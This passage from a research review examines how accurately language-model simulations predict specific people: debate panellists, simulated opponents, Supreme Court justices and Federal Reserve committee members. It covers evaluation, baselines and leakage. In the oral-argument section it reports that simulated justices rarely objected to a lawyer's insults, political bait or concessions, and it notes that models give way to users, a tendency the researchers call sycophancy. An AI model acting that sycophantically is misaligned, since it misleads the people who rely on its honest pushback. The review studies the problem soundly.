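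Many answers took no stance, so the study does not show that the model predicted the stance correctly 87% of the time. The study also has no baseline for stance. A Wikipedia paragraph usually names a politician's party, and someone who knew only the party might have guessed the stance just as often. The 14 pairs in which only the model addressed the question are also failed forecasts, because a debater who prepared for a direct answer would be surprised when her opponent changed the subject.

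People's judgments of authenticity did not help identify these errors. The correlation between similarity of content and perceived authenticity was −0.16, so simulated answers closer to the real ones tended to seem slightly less authentic. The two people who judged each item agreed only modestly, and noisy ratings weaken correlations. But noise is very unlikely to have turned a strong positive correlation into a slightly negative one across 520 pairs.

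A reply that sounds like a person is not evidence that the person would say it. Annette Hautli-Janisz, one of the researchers, told the University of Passau that it was "particularly problematic" that people judged answers with different content to be authentic, because someone could use such answers to misrepresent a speaker's views. An honest user's own simulation can mislead her in the same way. Raters' preferences for simulated judicial questions deserve the same caution.

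### Live speech, other possible answers and an old model

One objection is that the comparison was unfair to the panellists, who spoke live on national television without much time to prepare. Participants read transcripts of what they said next to text that a model had composed. This probably explains most of the simulated answers' advantage in coherence and relevance, and some of their advantage in authenticity. Herbold and colleagues found that answer length and spelling errors very probably could not account for the results, but the simulated answers could have been more polished in other ways. The real answers contained far more phrases such as "I think", while the simulated ones had a wider vocabulary and often reused every significant word of the question. A detection program could tell the two kinds apart with 89% accuracy, but the participants mostly didn't notice.

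Differences in polish cannot explain the differences in content, however, because removing the hesitations from a politician's answer does not change which side she takes. To control for polish, researchers could edit the real answers into tidy prose without changing the arguments, and ask people to compare them with the simulated ones.

Another objection is that a panellist could have given several different answers. A minister asked about rail strikes might talk about commuters one week and public-sector pay the next, so a good simulation could still choose the wrong topic for that week. The surveys showed that people do not always give the same answer two weeks later, even when they only have to tick a box. The ideal comparison would be a second answer from the same panellist to the same question, but no such recording exists.

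This is a good reason not to treat every difference in content as an error. It could easily explain the pairs with the same stance but different arguments. It explains the pairs with different stances less convincingly, although some panellists may have been undecided. It also does not make authenticity ratings more useful as forecasts, because participants rated whether the speaker *could* have said something, and a person could say many things that she will not say on the night.

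GPT-4 Turbo is also an old model, and it was given only one paragraph of biography. A model from late 2026 with an archive of someone's speeches would probably get more stances right and might learn which questions a politician tends to avoid. However, GPT-4 Turbo's training data ended well after the episodes aired. That data may have included reports of the programmes or of positions the panellists took later, so leakage may have improved its forecasts.

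A better model would not make strangers better judges of its answers. Even participants who said they knew the speaker at least somewhat gave almost the same distribution of ratings as the full sample, although this group was too small for a firm conclusion. In the messaging experiment by Guo and colleagues, by contrast, people who had known the volunteer for years usually ranked the real replies first. People who have only seen a politician on television probably don't know her that well.

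### When the simulated opponent starts to agree

The researchers chose *Question Time* answers that made sense on their own and did not refer to other panellists. An opponent in a real debate has to respond to attacks and hold a position for an hour, which simulated opponents have had trouble doing.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, studied simulated debates using GPT-3.5 and two small open models. They had the model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, then staged debates on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third debater received only the instruction "You are an American", to show the model's own leaning. After every round, each simulated debater privately rated from 0 to 10 how serious the issue was.

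The third debater's ratings stayed about the same, and the partisans' ratings moved towards them. The model leaned towards the Democratic view on every topic except illegal immigration, so the simulated Republicans' ratings moved the most. The drift still occurred when the researchers removed the third debater, and even when two Republicans talked to each other, which suggests it was not ordinary persuasion. Real people often do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

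To test whether the model's leaning was the cause, the researchers shifted it by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 answers it had produced while playing a Republican. They then reran the debates with the original life stories. All the debaters, including the Democrats, moved in the Republican direction. This is strong evidence that a simulated partisan's views depend partly on the underlying model, whatever the persona contains.

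In a follow-up with newer models, *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran ten-round debates with five models, including Llama 3.2 and GPT-4o-mini. A separate model scored each statement, so the results didn't rely on the debaters' descriptions of their own views. Simulated Republicans again shifted towards the centre, while Democrats mostly stayed where they were. But on some topics, groups of like-minded debaters became more extreme, as real people do. Drift towards the model's own view is therefore common, but it doesn't happen in every debate.

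Neither study compared the simulated debaters with particular real people. This comparison is needed because real people also change their minds in discussions, so a simulation that never changed its position would also be wrong. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison with 2,788 Americans in groups of four. Each group discussed one of 107 controversial statements, such as "Euthanasia can be justified". Participants privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, wrote short public posts and chatted with each of the other three members in turn, then rated their agreement again. The researchers built a simulated version of each participant from that person's demographics, initial opinion and first post, and had the simulated groups hold the rest of the discussion.

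The real groups came slightly closer together, and the simulated groups did so much more. One measure is the change in the standard deviation of private opinions within a group, where a more negative number means more agreement:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.10 | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.34 | −0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.48 | −0.22 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −0.58 | −0.08 |

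In one example, a participant wrote that mainstream news was biased and owned by billionaires, and still held that view in the last round. In the simulation, the same participant announced "a change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

The simulated participants seem to have been too responsive to their partners. Real people also moved towards their partners' views, but only a little. When Chuang and colleagues fitted a simple formula to participants' private opinions, it gave 92% of the weight in each round to the person's own previous view and 8% to the partner's. Predicting that people would keep their opinions would therefore probably be quite accurate. Llama 3.1's predictions of the final private opinion were off by an average of 1.8 points on the six-point scale, even though its prompt contained the person's opinion from half an hour earlier.

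Fine-tuning on other participants' discussions reduced Llama's error to about 1.0, and it also helped with topics that were not in the training data. This is more encouraging than the survey results, where fine-tuning often made predictions about individuals worse on new questions. The reason may be that the model had something simpler to learn here, which was to make the simulated people give in less easily. Removing the person's initial opinion and first post from GPT-4o-mini's memory made its groups converge about twice as much.

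These experiments used small or older models, and much of the drift may have disappeared in the models of late 2026. It is still worth checking for, because the effect on a rehearsal is so unhelpful. A debater who practises against an opponent that becomes more reasonable every round will overestimate her own arguments. (She may add to the problem herself, since models also tend to give way to their users.)

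### Losing the character

A model simulating an opponent can also slip out of character because the conversation is long. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, play eight fictional characters for more than 100 rounds. The models gradually lost the character's knowledge and style, and their answers became more like those they gave without a persona. The decline was greater when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks than when the user interviewed the character. The longest conversation with Gemini took up less than a tenth of the text it could handle, so the decline was not caused by running out of space.

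Asking a model if it is still in character may not reveal that it has drifted. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played people with different levels of ADHD symptoms. Their descriptions of themselves barely changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers rated the symptoms as less pronounced over time in models playing people with high or moderate levels. A simulated senator might likewise keep describing herself as a hardliner while her arguments become more moderate.

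Training on real records seems to help. *Point of Order* (2025) describes simulations of people who took part in recorded civic meetings. Fine-tuned versions were more consistent over long simulations than prompt-only versions, though not in every comparison. On a measure of how recognisable each speaker is, the average change between early and late turns fell from 0.128 to 0.080 with fine-tuning.

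Facts can also make a model abandon its role. In *When Roles Fail* (2026), models instructed to act as advocates when analysing political statements stopped doing so when their fact-checking pointed the other way, and moving or rewording the instructions did not solve this. This is a good habit for an assistant, but it makes a model worse at imitating a politician who repeats a false claim every week. Models may also handle personal attacks less well than people do. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (2026) compares how models and human political debaters respond to attacks on their character, and concludes that the models lack the humans' skill in combining logical arguments with a defence of their own reputation.

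### Did the opponent make the predicted arguments?

The most useful test for a debater would be to have a model list, before a debate, the arguments a particular opponent will make, and then count how many of them the opponent makes. No published study appears to have done this.

Debate software already makes similar predictions. TreeDebater, a system described by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025) in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, prepares by building a tree of possible attacks on each of its claims, possible replies to those attacks, and so on. It then calculates a claim's strength by subtracting the discounted strength of the best attack from the claim's own score. For example, if a claim scores 0.8, the best attack scores 0.6 and the discount is one half, the claim's strength is 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. If a reply to the attack scores 0.4, the attack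 weakens to 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4 and the claim recovers to 0.6.

This method sensibly prepares for the strongest opponent the model can imagine, who always picks the best available attack, but it doesn't predict what a particular person will say. Wang and colleagues evaluated the system by how persuasive people found it and how often it won. In full debates using Gemini 2.0 Flash, people preferred it 3.5 times as often as an earlier system. The system could get this result even if the other side never made most of the attacks in the tree.

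The study closest to the missing test is by Chuang and colleagues, which compared simulated posts with the posts people later wrote. But the participants were anonymous members of the public exchanging opinions, and the researchers scored stance and similarity of wording, not whether the model had anticipated particular arguments. A proper test could draw on collections that Chuang and colleagues list. One has more than 430,000 contributions by 1,978 members of the British parliament during question time, and another has 108 debates between invited experts. Models may have seen many of these exchanges in training, so they would be best for developing the scoring method and measuring how often a party's standard talking points come up. The forecasts should be about debates that have not happened yet.

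## Supreme Court justices questioning lawyers

Before the US Supreme Court decides a case, its nine justices question the lawyers for each side in a public hearing called oral argument. The justices have already read long written arguments, called briefs, so a lawyer makes only a short opening statement before the questions start. Transcripts record every question and who asked it, which lets researchers compare a simulated justice with the real one much more closely than they can compare speakers in most debates.

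Lawyers prepare with moot courts, practice hearings in which other people play the justices. Clients with enough money can hire former judges for this. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dale Ho, then a civil rights lawyer, practiced more cheaply by arguing in front of a mirror while flipping over index cards with questions on them.

A lawyer needs five votes, and a justice's question often shows what is keeping that justice from voting for her client. If she knows that one justice will worry about the wording of a statute and another about its effect on future cases, she can prepare an answer for each. The justices are also promising subjects for simulation because their record is large. According to TaxProf Blog's *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric* (2026), a justice might hear 70 cases a term for more than two decades,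 while most lawyers who argue before the Court do so in five to twenty cases.

### Predicting the next question

Zhang and colleagues gave language models the facts of a case, the legal question, the transcript so far and the name of the justice who spoke next. The models had to produce what that justice would say. The transcripts came from 62 cases, which the researchers divided into 168 sections. Each section begins with a lawyer's opening statement and has 89 turns on average. (The researchers date the cases to the first half of 2024 in one place and to the 2024–25 term in another. The cases they quote are from the 2024–25 term.)

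The researchers built eight simulators in two designs. In the simpler design, they prompted one of five models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 32B or gpt-oss-120b) to play a particular justice. One version of the prompt added a short profile of the justice's legal philosophy and politics. Another told the model that it was judging the final of a student moot court competition and should call out even the smallest logical errors.

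In the other design, Gemini, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b also had tools to search the case's filings and legal commentary and to look up a justice's voting history. They could take up to ten steps before answering.

Zhang and colleagues evaluated the simulators on 20 measures rather than counting exact matches, because a justice could reasonably ask many different questions at any point. The measures cover the issues the simulators raised, the kinds of question they asked, how realistic they seemed to people, and how the simulators reacted to a lawyer's mistakes and provocations.

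### Did the simulators raise the right issues?

To measure issue coverage, the researchers randomly chose 30 sections and had a model list the legal issues that came up in each. Every simulator then responded to the lawyer's opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, which produced 27 questions per section. Another model checked which listed issues these questions covered under two rules. The broad rule requires a question to address some aspect of an issue, and the narrow rule requires it to address every aspect.

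One of the cases, *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Zuch*, concerned a taxpayer's dispute with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An issue at oral argument was whether decisions by the agency's Appeals Office are formal and binding, or informal and without future legal effect. A simulated justice asked why the taxpayer could not appeal such a decision to the Tax Court, even if the IRS later got its money some other way. The question counts as a match under the broad rule, because whether someone can appeal a decision bears on whether it is binding. It does not count under the narrow rule, because the justice asked about the court's jurisdiction and not directly about whether the decision was formal or informal.

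Five of the eight simulators covered more than 60% of the issues under the broad rule. Under the narrow rule, the best covered only 41%. Some cases were much easier to anticipate than others. The best simulator for a section covered about half of the issues in some cases and about 90% in others. Search tools did not reliably help. Gemini and gpt-oss-120b both ranked higher on broad coverage without them.

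The useful figure for a lawyer is probably between 41% and the broad scores. A lawyer who had prepared for the simulated tax question would have been at least partly ready for the real issue. But an issue can also count as covered when the simulated question would have been little help.

The pooled questions show how well a simulator anticipates the topics raised in court, not how well it imitates a particular justice. If the real Justice Kagan raised an issue and only the simulated Justice Alito raised it too, the simulator still gets credit. Zhang and colleagues did not report whether the simulated Alito's questions resemble the real Alito's more than they resemble Kagan's.

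The coverage scores also have no baseline. An obvious one would be 27 questions from the same model without instructions to play any justice, and another would be a list of the issues in the briefs, which any competent lawyer will have read. Some of the issues used for scoring may have come from the opening statement that the simulator had just seen, because the researchers asked for every issue "raised or discussed" in the section. Simulators also aren't penalized for asking about issues that never arise, so asking more questions can only help.

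The scores depend on the grader too. It was gpt-oss-120b, which was also one of the models under test and ranked first on broad coverage. (The researchers name it as the best model under the narrow rule in one place, but name Qwen3 and Gemini with tools in another.)

### The tariff case

The difference between predicting a topic and predicting a question also matters for the best-known use of AI to prepare for oral argument. Neal Katyal argued against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court in November 2025 and won. In a TED Talk released in May 2026, he said he had practised with a system built with the legal AI company Harvey. He said he had trained it on every question the justices had asked in 25 years and everything they had written, and that it predicted many of their questions, "sometimes almost word for word".

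Greil (2026), in *Some Technical Questions About SCOTUS AI*, points out that Katyal did not say how many questions the system predicted or how many of them came up. A system that produces hundreds of questions will get some right. In the most striking example, Katyal said the system predicted a month before the argument that Justice Barrett would ask about licence fees. Greil, a law professor who has built a competing tool, doubts that this required much knowledge of her. When the system made the prediction, the government had already filed a brief discussing an earlier case in which licences were important. Forms of the word "license" came up more than a hundred times at the argument, and several justices pursued the subject.

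The transcript also shows why the wording of such a question is so hard to predict. *The Supreme Court Hears the Trump Tariff Case* (Turley, 2025) quotes an exchange in which Barrett told Katyal she thought he had conceded to Justice Gorsuch that a tariff and a licensing fee were functionally the same. Katyal replied that he had not. To predict that question a month earlier, a system would also have had to predict what Katyal would say to Gorsuch.

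Blackman (2026), in *Let's Talk about Neal Katyal's TED Talk*, compared the system's predictions with what the justices asked. Zhang and colleagues write in *Facts & Fictions* (2026), a blog post about their own study, that Blackman criticized many of the predictions for matching the real questions only in topic. They say this fits their finding that simulators cover issues broadly but miss the details. Even so, questions that any expert would have thought of would help a lawyer who cannot afford several moot courts.

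### Realistic questions of too few kinds

Real justices may ask a question to learn a fact about the case or to help a lawyer they agree with, and sometimes they are talking to another justice or making a joke. Zhang and colleagues sorted the real and simulated turns using three classification schemes, and under each one the simulated turns were heavily concentrated in one or two categories. The simulators mostly criticized the lawyer's position or asked about its implications, and their most common subject was how to interpret statutes.

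For lawyers practising with the simulators, the shortage of hypothetical questions is a more serious gap than the lack of jokes, which hardly matters. Justices use hypotheticals to find the limits of a rule that a lawyer proposes. If she argues that the government may punish anyone who helps a banned group, for instance, a justice might ask about a man who raises money for a mosque without knowing that the group controls it. The researchers report "some coverage" of hypotheticals in their paper but say in the blog post that simulators almost never ask them. Either way, a lawyer who trains only with these simulators will get too little practice at answering hypotheticals.

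The questions nevertheless seemed realistic to readers. Law students and graduate researchers working on AI and law saw pairs of possible next turns and chose the more realistic one, called a tie, or marked both as bad. A turn got one point for a win and half a point for a tie, and the score is total points divided by total comparisons.

| Source of the turn | Score | Comparisons in which both turns were bad |
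|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | 55.6% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.6% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.3% | 15.1% |
| The real justice | 41.1% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o with tools | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35.5% | 18.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.9% | 18.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b with tools | 21.4% | 23.7% |

Four simulators scored higher than the real justices, but these scores include comparisons between simulators, so they do not show how often readers preferred each one to a real justice. In the 152 comparisons between a real turn and a simulated one, readers preferred the simulated turn 55 times and the real one 46 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The published totals imply that all the comparisons came from only 19 moments in the transcripts.

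Zhang and colleagues instructed the simulators to probe the lawyer's argument, whereas a real justice sometimes makes a neutral remark about procedure or courtroom logistics. A reader may well prefer the probing question, even though the remark is what the justice said, so the researchers do not conclude that the models question lawyers better than the justices do. As with the *Question Time* ratings, a response can seem realistic without accurately predicting what the person said.

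Without tools, gpt-oss-120b ranked first on broad issue coverage but second to last on realism. Readers noticed that it often confused which side the lawyer represented, a mistake the coverage measure might not detect.

### Rudeness, political bait and changing sides

To test whether simulated justices would stand up to a lawyer, the researchers had GPT-4o write 150 remarks that no sensible lawyer would make. The lawyer broke courtroom decorum in 50 of them, baited the justice with opposing political views in another 50, and conceded much of her argument to the other side in the rest. Each simulator then responded as the justice, and Qwen3 32B judged whether the simulated justice had objected.

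In one example, the lawyer answers a question about a rule from 1946 by suggesting that everyone in court start wearing fedoras and smoking cigars. Llama's simulated justice says that he is not amused and asks for a more substantive answer. GPT-4o's simulated justice calmly moves on to the text of the rule.

Even the best simulators objected to breaches of decorum less than 40% of the time. For political bait and changing sides, every simulator objected less than 10% of the time, and only the Gemini versions objected at a notable rate.

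Yet the same simulators were, on the whole, more adversarial than real justices. When Qwen3 32B rated the tone of ordinary turns from competitive to cooperative, it rated more of the simulated turns as competitive than the real ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the simulators asking a substantive legal question at every turn, while real hearings typically begin with neutral questions about the background.

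The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A response counts as at least slightly competitive if it challenges what the lawyer said, and a hard question about a statute does that. But a justice can ask such a question without noticing that the lawyer has just abandoned her case. For example, GPT-4o replied to the fedora remark with a fairly tough question that ignored the insult.

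The simulators could also spot errors in a lawyer's reasoning when the error lay within a single remark. The test used 176 constructed remarks, each containing one of ten kinds of error. For seven of those kinds, the best simulators caught more than 80% of the errors. For example, when a lawyer said her client would "always" face discrimination, a simulated Justice Alito called the claim "a rather breathtaking statement". The simulators were worse at spotting misused numbers and unrepresentative samples.

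Zhang and colleagues interpret the failure to object as sycophancy, and suggest that training on human preferences discourages models from disagreeing with users. This is plausible, but the prompts may be partly responsible. The standard prompt told the model that what mattered most was to "fully flesh out an advocate's argument", which is a reason to ignore an insult and return to the law. But GPT-4o ignored the fedora remark even under the moot court prompt, which told it to ask very difficult questions and call out the smallest errors.

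The test may also make the simulators look worse than they were. A response to political bait counted as an objection only if it called out inconsistent argumentation, so a justice who forcefully rejected the political claim might not have counted. In one example where a lawyer changes sides, the simulated justice restates the position that the lawyer held "until a moment ago" and asks, "Is that still your position?" The researchers label this response sycophantic, but many lawyers would hear it as a challenge.

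Another possible problem is that, according to a footnote, the grader applied all three tests to all 150 remarks. If the published rates use that total as the denominator, even a perfect simulator would score low, because most of the remarks contained no change of sides to object to. The description of the results suggests that the rates use only the matching remarks, which would avoid this problem.

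The study also assumes that real justices would object, but does not measure how often they do. Lawyers rarely mention fedoras in Supreme Court arguments, so a direct comparison may be impossible. Apparent concessions are more common, and Barrett caught one in her question to Katyal. Researchers could find others in the transcripts, count how often the justices responded, and test the simulators on the same exchanges.

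If a simulated justice doesn't object, a lawyer should not conclude that her answers were consistent. All the models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may object more readily. A lawyer can test her own simulator by deliberately contradicting herself and seeing whether it points out the contradiction.

### Predicting votes

Katyal also credited his system with finding a way for Chief Justice Roberts to vote against the tariffs. That is a forecast of a decision, which Greil rightly distinguishes from a list of likely questions. Predicted votes are much easier to score than predicted questions. The Economist's SCOTUSbot tool builds a digital twin of each justice from votes, speeches and writings and uses it to predict rulings. Its article *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* reports that two earlier versions were "reasonably accurate".

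For cases the Court has already decided, the main difficulty is leakage, meaning that a model may have seen the decision in its training data. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, on 110 cases that each had one majority opinion and one dissent. The models received the facts and a yes-or-no legal question, and had to predict how the justice who wrote each opinion answered it. Instead of the justice's name, they received a profile that rated the justice on 14 scales, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose. A model had produced these ratings by reading the justice's earlier opinions.

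The two authors in each case gave opposite answers. A model without a profile gives the same answer for both, so it is right exactly half the time, which makes 50% a natural baseline.

| Information | Right about the majority's author | Right about the dissenter | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profile, average of ten models | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Profile, average of ten models | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |
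| Profile, Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best model) | 89.1% | 53.3% | 71.2% |

The first row shows the leakage, because the models matched the Court's ruling 90.9% of the time without knowing whose answer they were predicting. Always giving the more common answer would have matched it only 57.3% of the time, so the models were mostly remembering the rulings. The profiles helped them move away from the remembered answer when the justice had dissented, but on average the models still got most dissenters wrong.

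The improvement from 50% to 61.7% shows that the profiles contained useful information, but that information may just be whether a justice is liberal or conservative, rather than the justice's legal philosophy. When Zheng and colleagues removed the scale closest to political ideology, the profiles still improved accuracy by about 10 points, compared with about 12 for the full profiles. But several of the remaining scales, such as whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves, also tend to separate liberal justices from conservative ones. A prediction based only on the party of the president who appointed the justice would be a better baseline.

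Ideology is an important baseline for new cases too. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) evaluated GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case from the term that began in October 2025. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but much of their accuracy on individual justices reflected the Court's usual ideological alignment. They also predicted too many ideologically divided rulings, especially in politically charged cases that the Court resolved on narrow, technical grounds. A lawyer who relied on those predictions might prepare for the political dispute and neglect the technical point that decides the case.

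Training a model specifically on the Court seems to work fairly well. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a model on fifteen years of decisions, filings and oral arguments, then tested it on the term that began in October 2024. The model doesn't simulate a justice speaking, but its results are a useful comparison. It correctly predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes. In the leading human prediction contest that term, predictions were correct for 80% of votes and 76% of outcomes.

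A forecaster can do worse on votes and better on outcomes because five votes are enough to decide a case. Someone who predicts a 6–3 reversal when the Court reverses unanimously gets a third of the votes wrong but the outcome right. The model's lead on outcomes is only three or four cases in a term of about sixty, so it may not last.

Stiglitz also trained versions of the model with and without the oral arguments, to see how much the hearings add to the written record. Including them noticeably improved the predictions, although many scholars consider oral argument to be just for show. The improvement was large for Jackson and Sotomayor and almost zero for Alito, Thomas and Barrett.

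## Central bankers setting interest rates

Interest-rate decisions test a simulation more precisely than court rulings do, because the answer is a number. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets a target range for the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight. It has eight scheduled meetings a year and usually moves the range by 25 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) or not at all. Twelve people vote: the seven governors in Washington and five of the twelve presidents of the regional Reserve Banks. They talk at length before the meeting, the chair proposes a rate that most of them can accept, and nearly everyone votes for it. Fewer than 6% of votes cast between 1978 and 2023 were dissents, according to research that Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) cite in an early draft of *FOMC In Silico*, and no governor dissented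 from 2005 to 2022. Because members usually vote together, the committee's decision is much easier to predict than any one member's opinions.

### Inside the simulated meeting

*MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) used language models to simulate the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). The most thorough attempt so far is the July 2026 version of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, plays all twelve voters.

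The software first collects the economic data available at the time of the meeting, along with the rate and public statement from the previous meeting. For current meetings, it can add news, regional reports and members' recent speeches. Each simulated member also receives a persona, which was a biography in the historical test. For current meetings, the persona also reflects the member's recent speeches, with the most weight on the latest. The April 2026 persona of Kevin Warsh, who became chair that year, describes him as a hawk by conviction who thinks current conditions justify cuts. Hawks prefer higher rates to control inflation, while doves prefer lower rates to support jobs.

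Each member then privately names a preferred rate and a level of confidence. The software converts a confidence of *c* into a standard deviation of 25 × (1 − *c*)/*c* basis points, so a member who is 50% confident has a standard deviation of 25 and one who is 80% confident has about 6. When members hear an argument, they treat it as a noisy signal of the right rate and move part of the way towards it. If a colleague argues for a rate 25 basis points higher, and the signal also has a standard deviation of 25, the member who is 50% confident moves up by 12.5 basis points and the one who is 80% confident moves up by about 1.5.

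The chair opens the discussion without naming a rate. In the first round, members assess the economy, with the most junior speaking first. In the second round, they say which rate they favour. The chair then proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members are unhappy, and calls a vote. If a majority dissents, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates instead.

### How well did it predict the rate?

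Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation for 218 meetings between February 2000 and June 2026. They compared its results with a forecast of no change and with a Taylor rule, a formula that calculates a rate from inflation and the state of the economy. They also tested a version without the discussion, using a mathematical voting model to combine the same simulated opinions.

| Forecast | Mean error, all 218 meetings (basis points) | Direction right, all meetings | Mean error, 74 rate changes (basis points) | Direction right, 74 rate changes |
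|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

"Direction" means a rise, a cut or a hold, and a predicted move of less than 12.5 basis points counts as a hold.

The simulation easily beat the Taylor rule. It also beat the no-change forecast by a wide margin at the 74 meetings where the Fed changed rates, but a no-change forecast is wrong at those meetings by definition. At the other 144 meetings the no-change forecast was exactly right, while the simulation missed by about 6 basis points on average, partly because it doesn't round its answers to the Fed's usual steps. The simulation came within 25 basis points of the true rate 94.5% of the time, only modestly more often than the no-change forecast, which did so 88.1%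 of the time.

A tougher baseline would be to predict that the Fed will repeat its last decision, since it tends to raise or cut rates several times in a row. Kazinnik and Sinclair don't report this comparison, but their results by period imply that the simulation got the direction right at 29 of the 36 meetings from January 2022 to June 2026. Predicting a repeat would have been right at 28.

The other missing comparison is with the interest-rate futures market, where investors bet on the Fed's next move. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) also lacks this comparison. It reports that another simulated committee, which uses GPT-4o, correctly predicted 15 of 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024. That system receives the odds implied by futures prices, so it needs to beat those odds to show that the simulation adds anything. The paper's main comparisons are with statistical models and MiniFed.

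In the 218-meeting test, each run started from the actual rate and statement of the previous meeting. This is fair, because a real forecaster would have both, but it starts the simulation close to the answer, and the statement may contain clues about the next move. Kazinnik and Sinclair's slides from March 2026 describe a separate test that fed each simulated decision into the next meeting, so errors could build up. The errors rose sharply when policy changed course, although the simulation still did better than the alternatives for most of the period. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an economist at the European Central Bank, notes in his *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* that accuracy was much lower in this test.

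The simulation was also poor at predicting unusually large moves. The Fed raised rates by 75 basis points four times in 2022. Kazinnik and Sinclair write that the simulated committee chose 50 each time, but the rates they list imply rises of only 23 to 38. When the Fed cut by 50 in September 2024, the simulated committee barely changed its rate. It seems to have been good at continuing in the direction the Fed was already going, but much worse at judging how far the Fed would go.

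Discussion did not improve the forecasts, as the second row of the table shows, but it did make the members agree more. Removing the economic round or the chair's opening raised the number of dissents by about 40%. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that deliberation builds consensus, which may well be true of the real committee. But simulated debaters in other experiments also converged much more than real people did, so some of this agreement may come from the language model. The forecast comparison also changed between versions of the study. In Holm-Hadulla's March summary, the simulation's error was 29% smaller than that of the benchmark without discussion, but by July the benchmark's error was slightly smaller.

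### Did GPT-4o remember the decisions?

GPT-4o's training data end in October 2023, so they could include 196 of the 218 decisions. To test how much the model had memorized, Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to state each decision without giving it any economic data. It got 97.2% right.

They argue that the simulation nevertheless did not rely on this memory, because its errors were about the same before and after the training cutoff. However, the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed changed rates at only six of the 22, and the published figures make it possible to work out how a no-change forecast would have done in each period:

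| Forecast | Mean error, 196 meetings before the cutoff (basis points) | Mean error, 22 meetings after the cutoff (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| No change | 13.1 | 8.0 |

The simulation's advantage over the simplest possible forecast therefore disappeared once the model could no longer have known the answers, as one would expect if memory had been helping. It could also have disappeared by chance, because there were only six changes. In addition, the simulation's unrounded answers put it at a disadvantage when rates stay the same.

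The paper's other argument that the model isn't just copying remembered outcomes is better. Nine of the ten largest errors came at meetings whose outcome GPT-4o could recall. At one of these, the emergency meeting of March 2020, the Fed cut rates by 100 basis points and the simulated committee cut them by about 35. A model that copied the remembered outcome would not make this mistake. But a model that remembered only that rates fell sharply that spring might use that to predict a cut and still get its size badly wrong.

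Forecasts recorded before the decision avoid the problem, but so far there are very few. On 10 April 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair recorded predictions of a cut in April and a rise in June, and the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the simulation gets both meetings right, but they ran it after the outcomes were known, as they acknowledge. Since July 2026, they have planned to file each forecast five to seven days before the meeting, alongside the odds from two prediction markets. That should eventually provide a clean test and the market baseline that the backtest lacks.

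### Right about the committee, wrong about its members?

A simulation can predict the committee's decision even if it is wrong about every member. If it swapped the opinions of a hawk and a dove, for example, the median would stay the same. The Blockworks newsletter *SimFOMC* overlooks this when it says the system predicts members' votes with "uncanny accuracy". Kazinnik and Sinclair report no systematic comparison between the simulated members' votes and the real ones, even though they simulated all 218 committees and the real votes are public.

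The simulated committee produces a realistic number of dissents only because Kazinnik and Sinclair tuned the threshold for dissenting to match the historical rate of roughly 4 to 8% of votes. The match therefore doesn't show whether the right people dissent. The natural baseline is to predict that everyone votes with the chair, which is correct for more than 94% of individual votes but never identifies a dissenter.

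There are a few cases in which one can check particular members, and the results are mixed. In July 2025 two governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, dissented in favour of lower rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair simulated that meeting in their 2025 draft. The simulated Waller wanted the lowest rate of the twelve, which was a real success. The simulated Bowman argued for a rate slightly above the one the committee adopted, and nobody dissented in any of the runs. (The published run used news collected up to 31 July, the day after the meeting, so it wasn't a true forecast anyway.)

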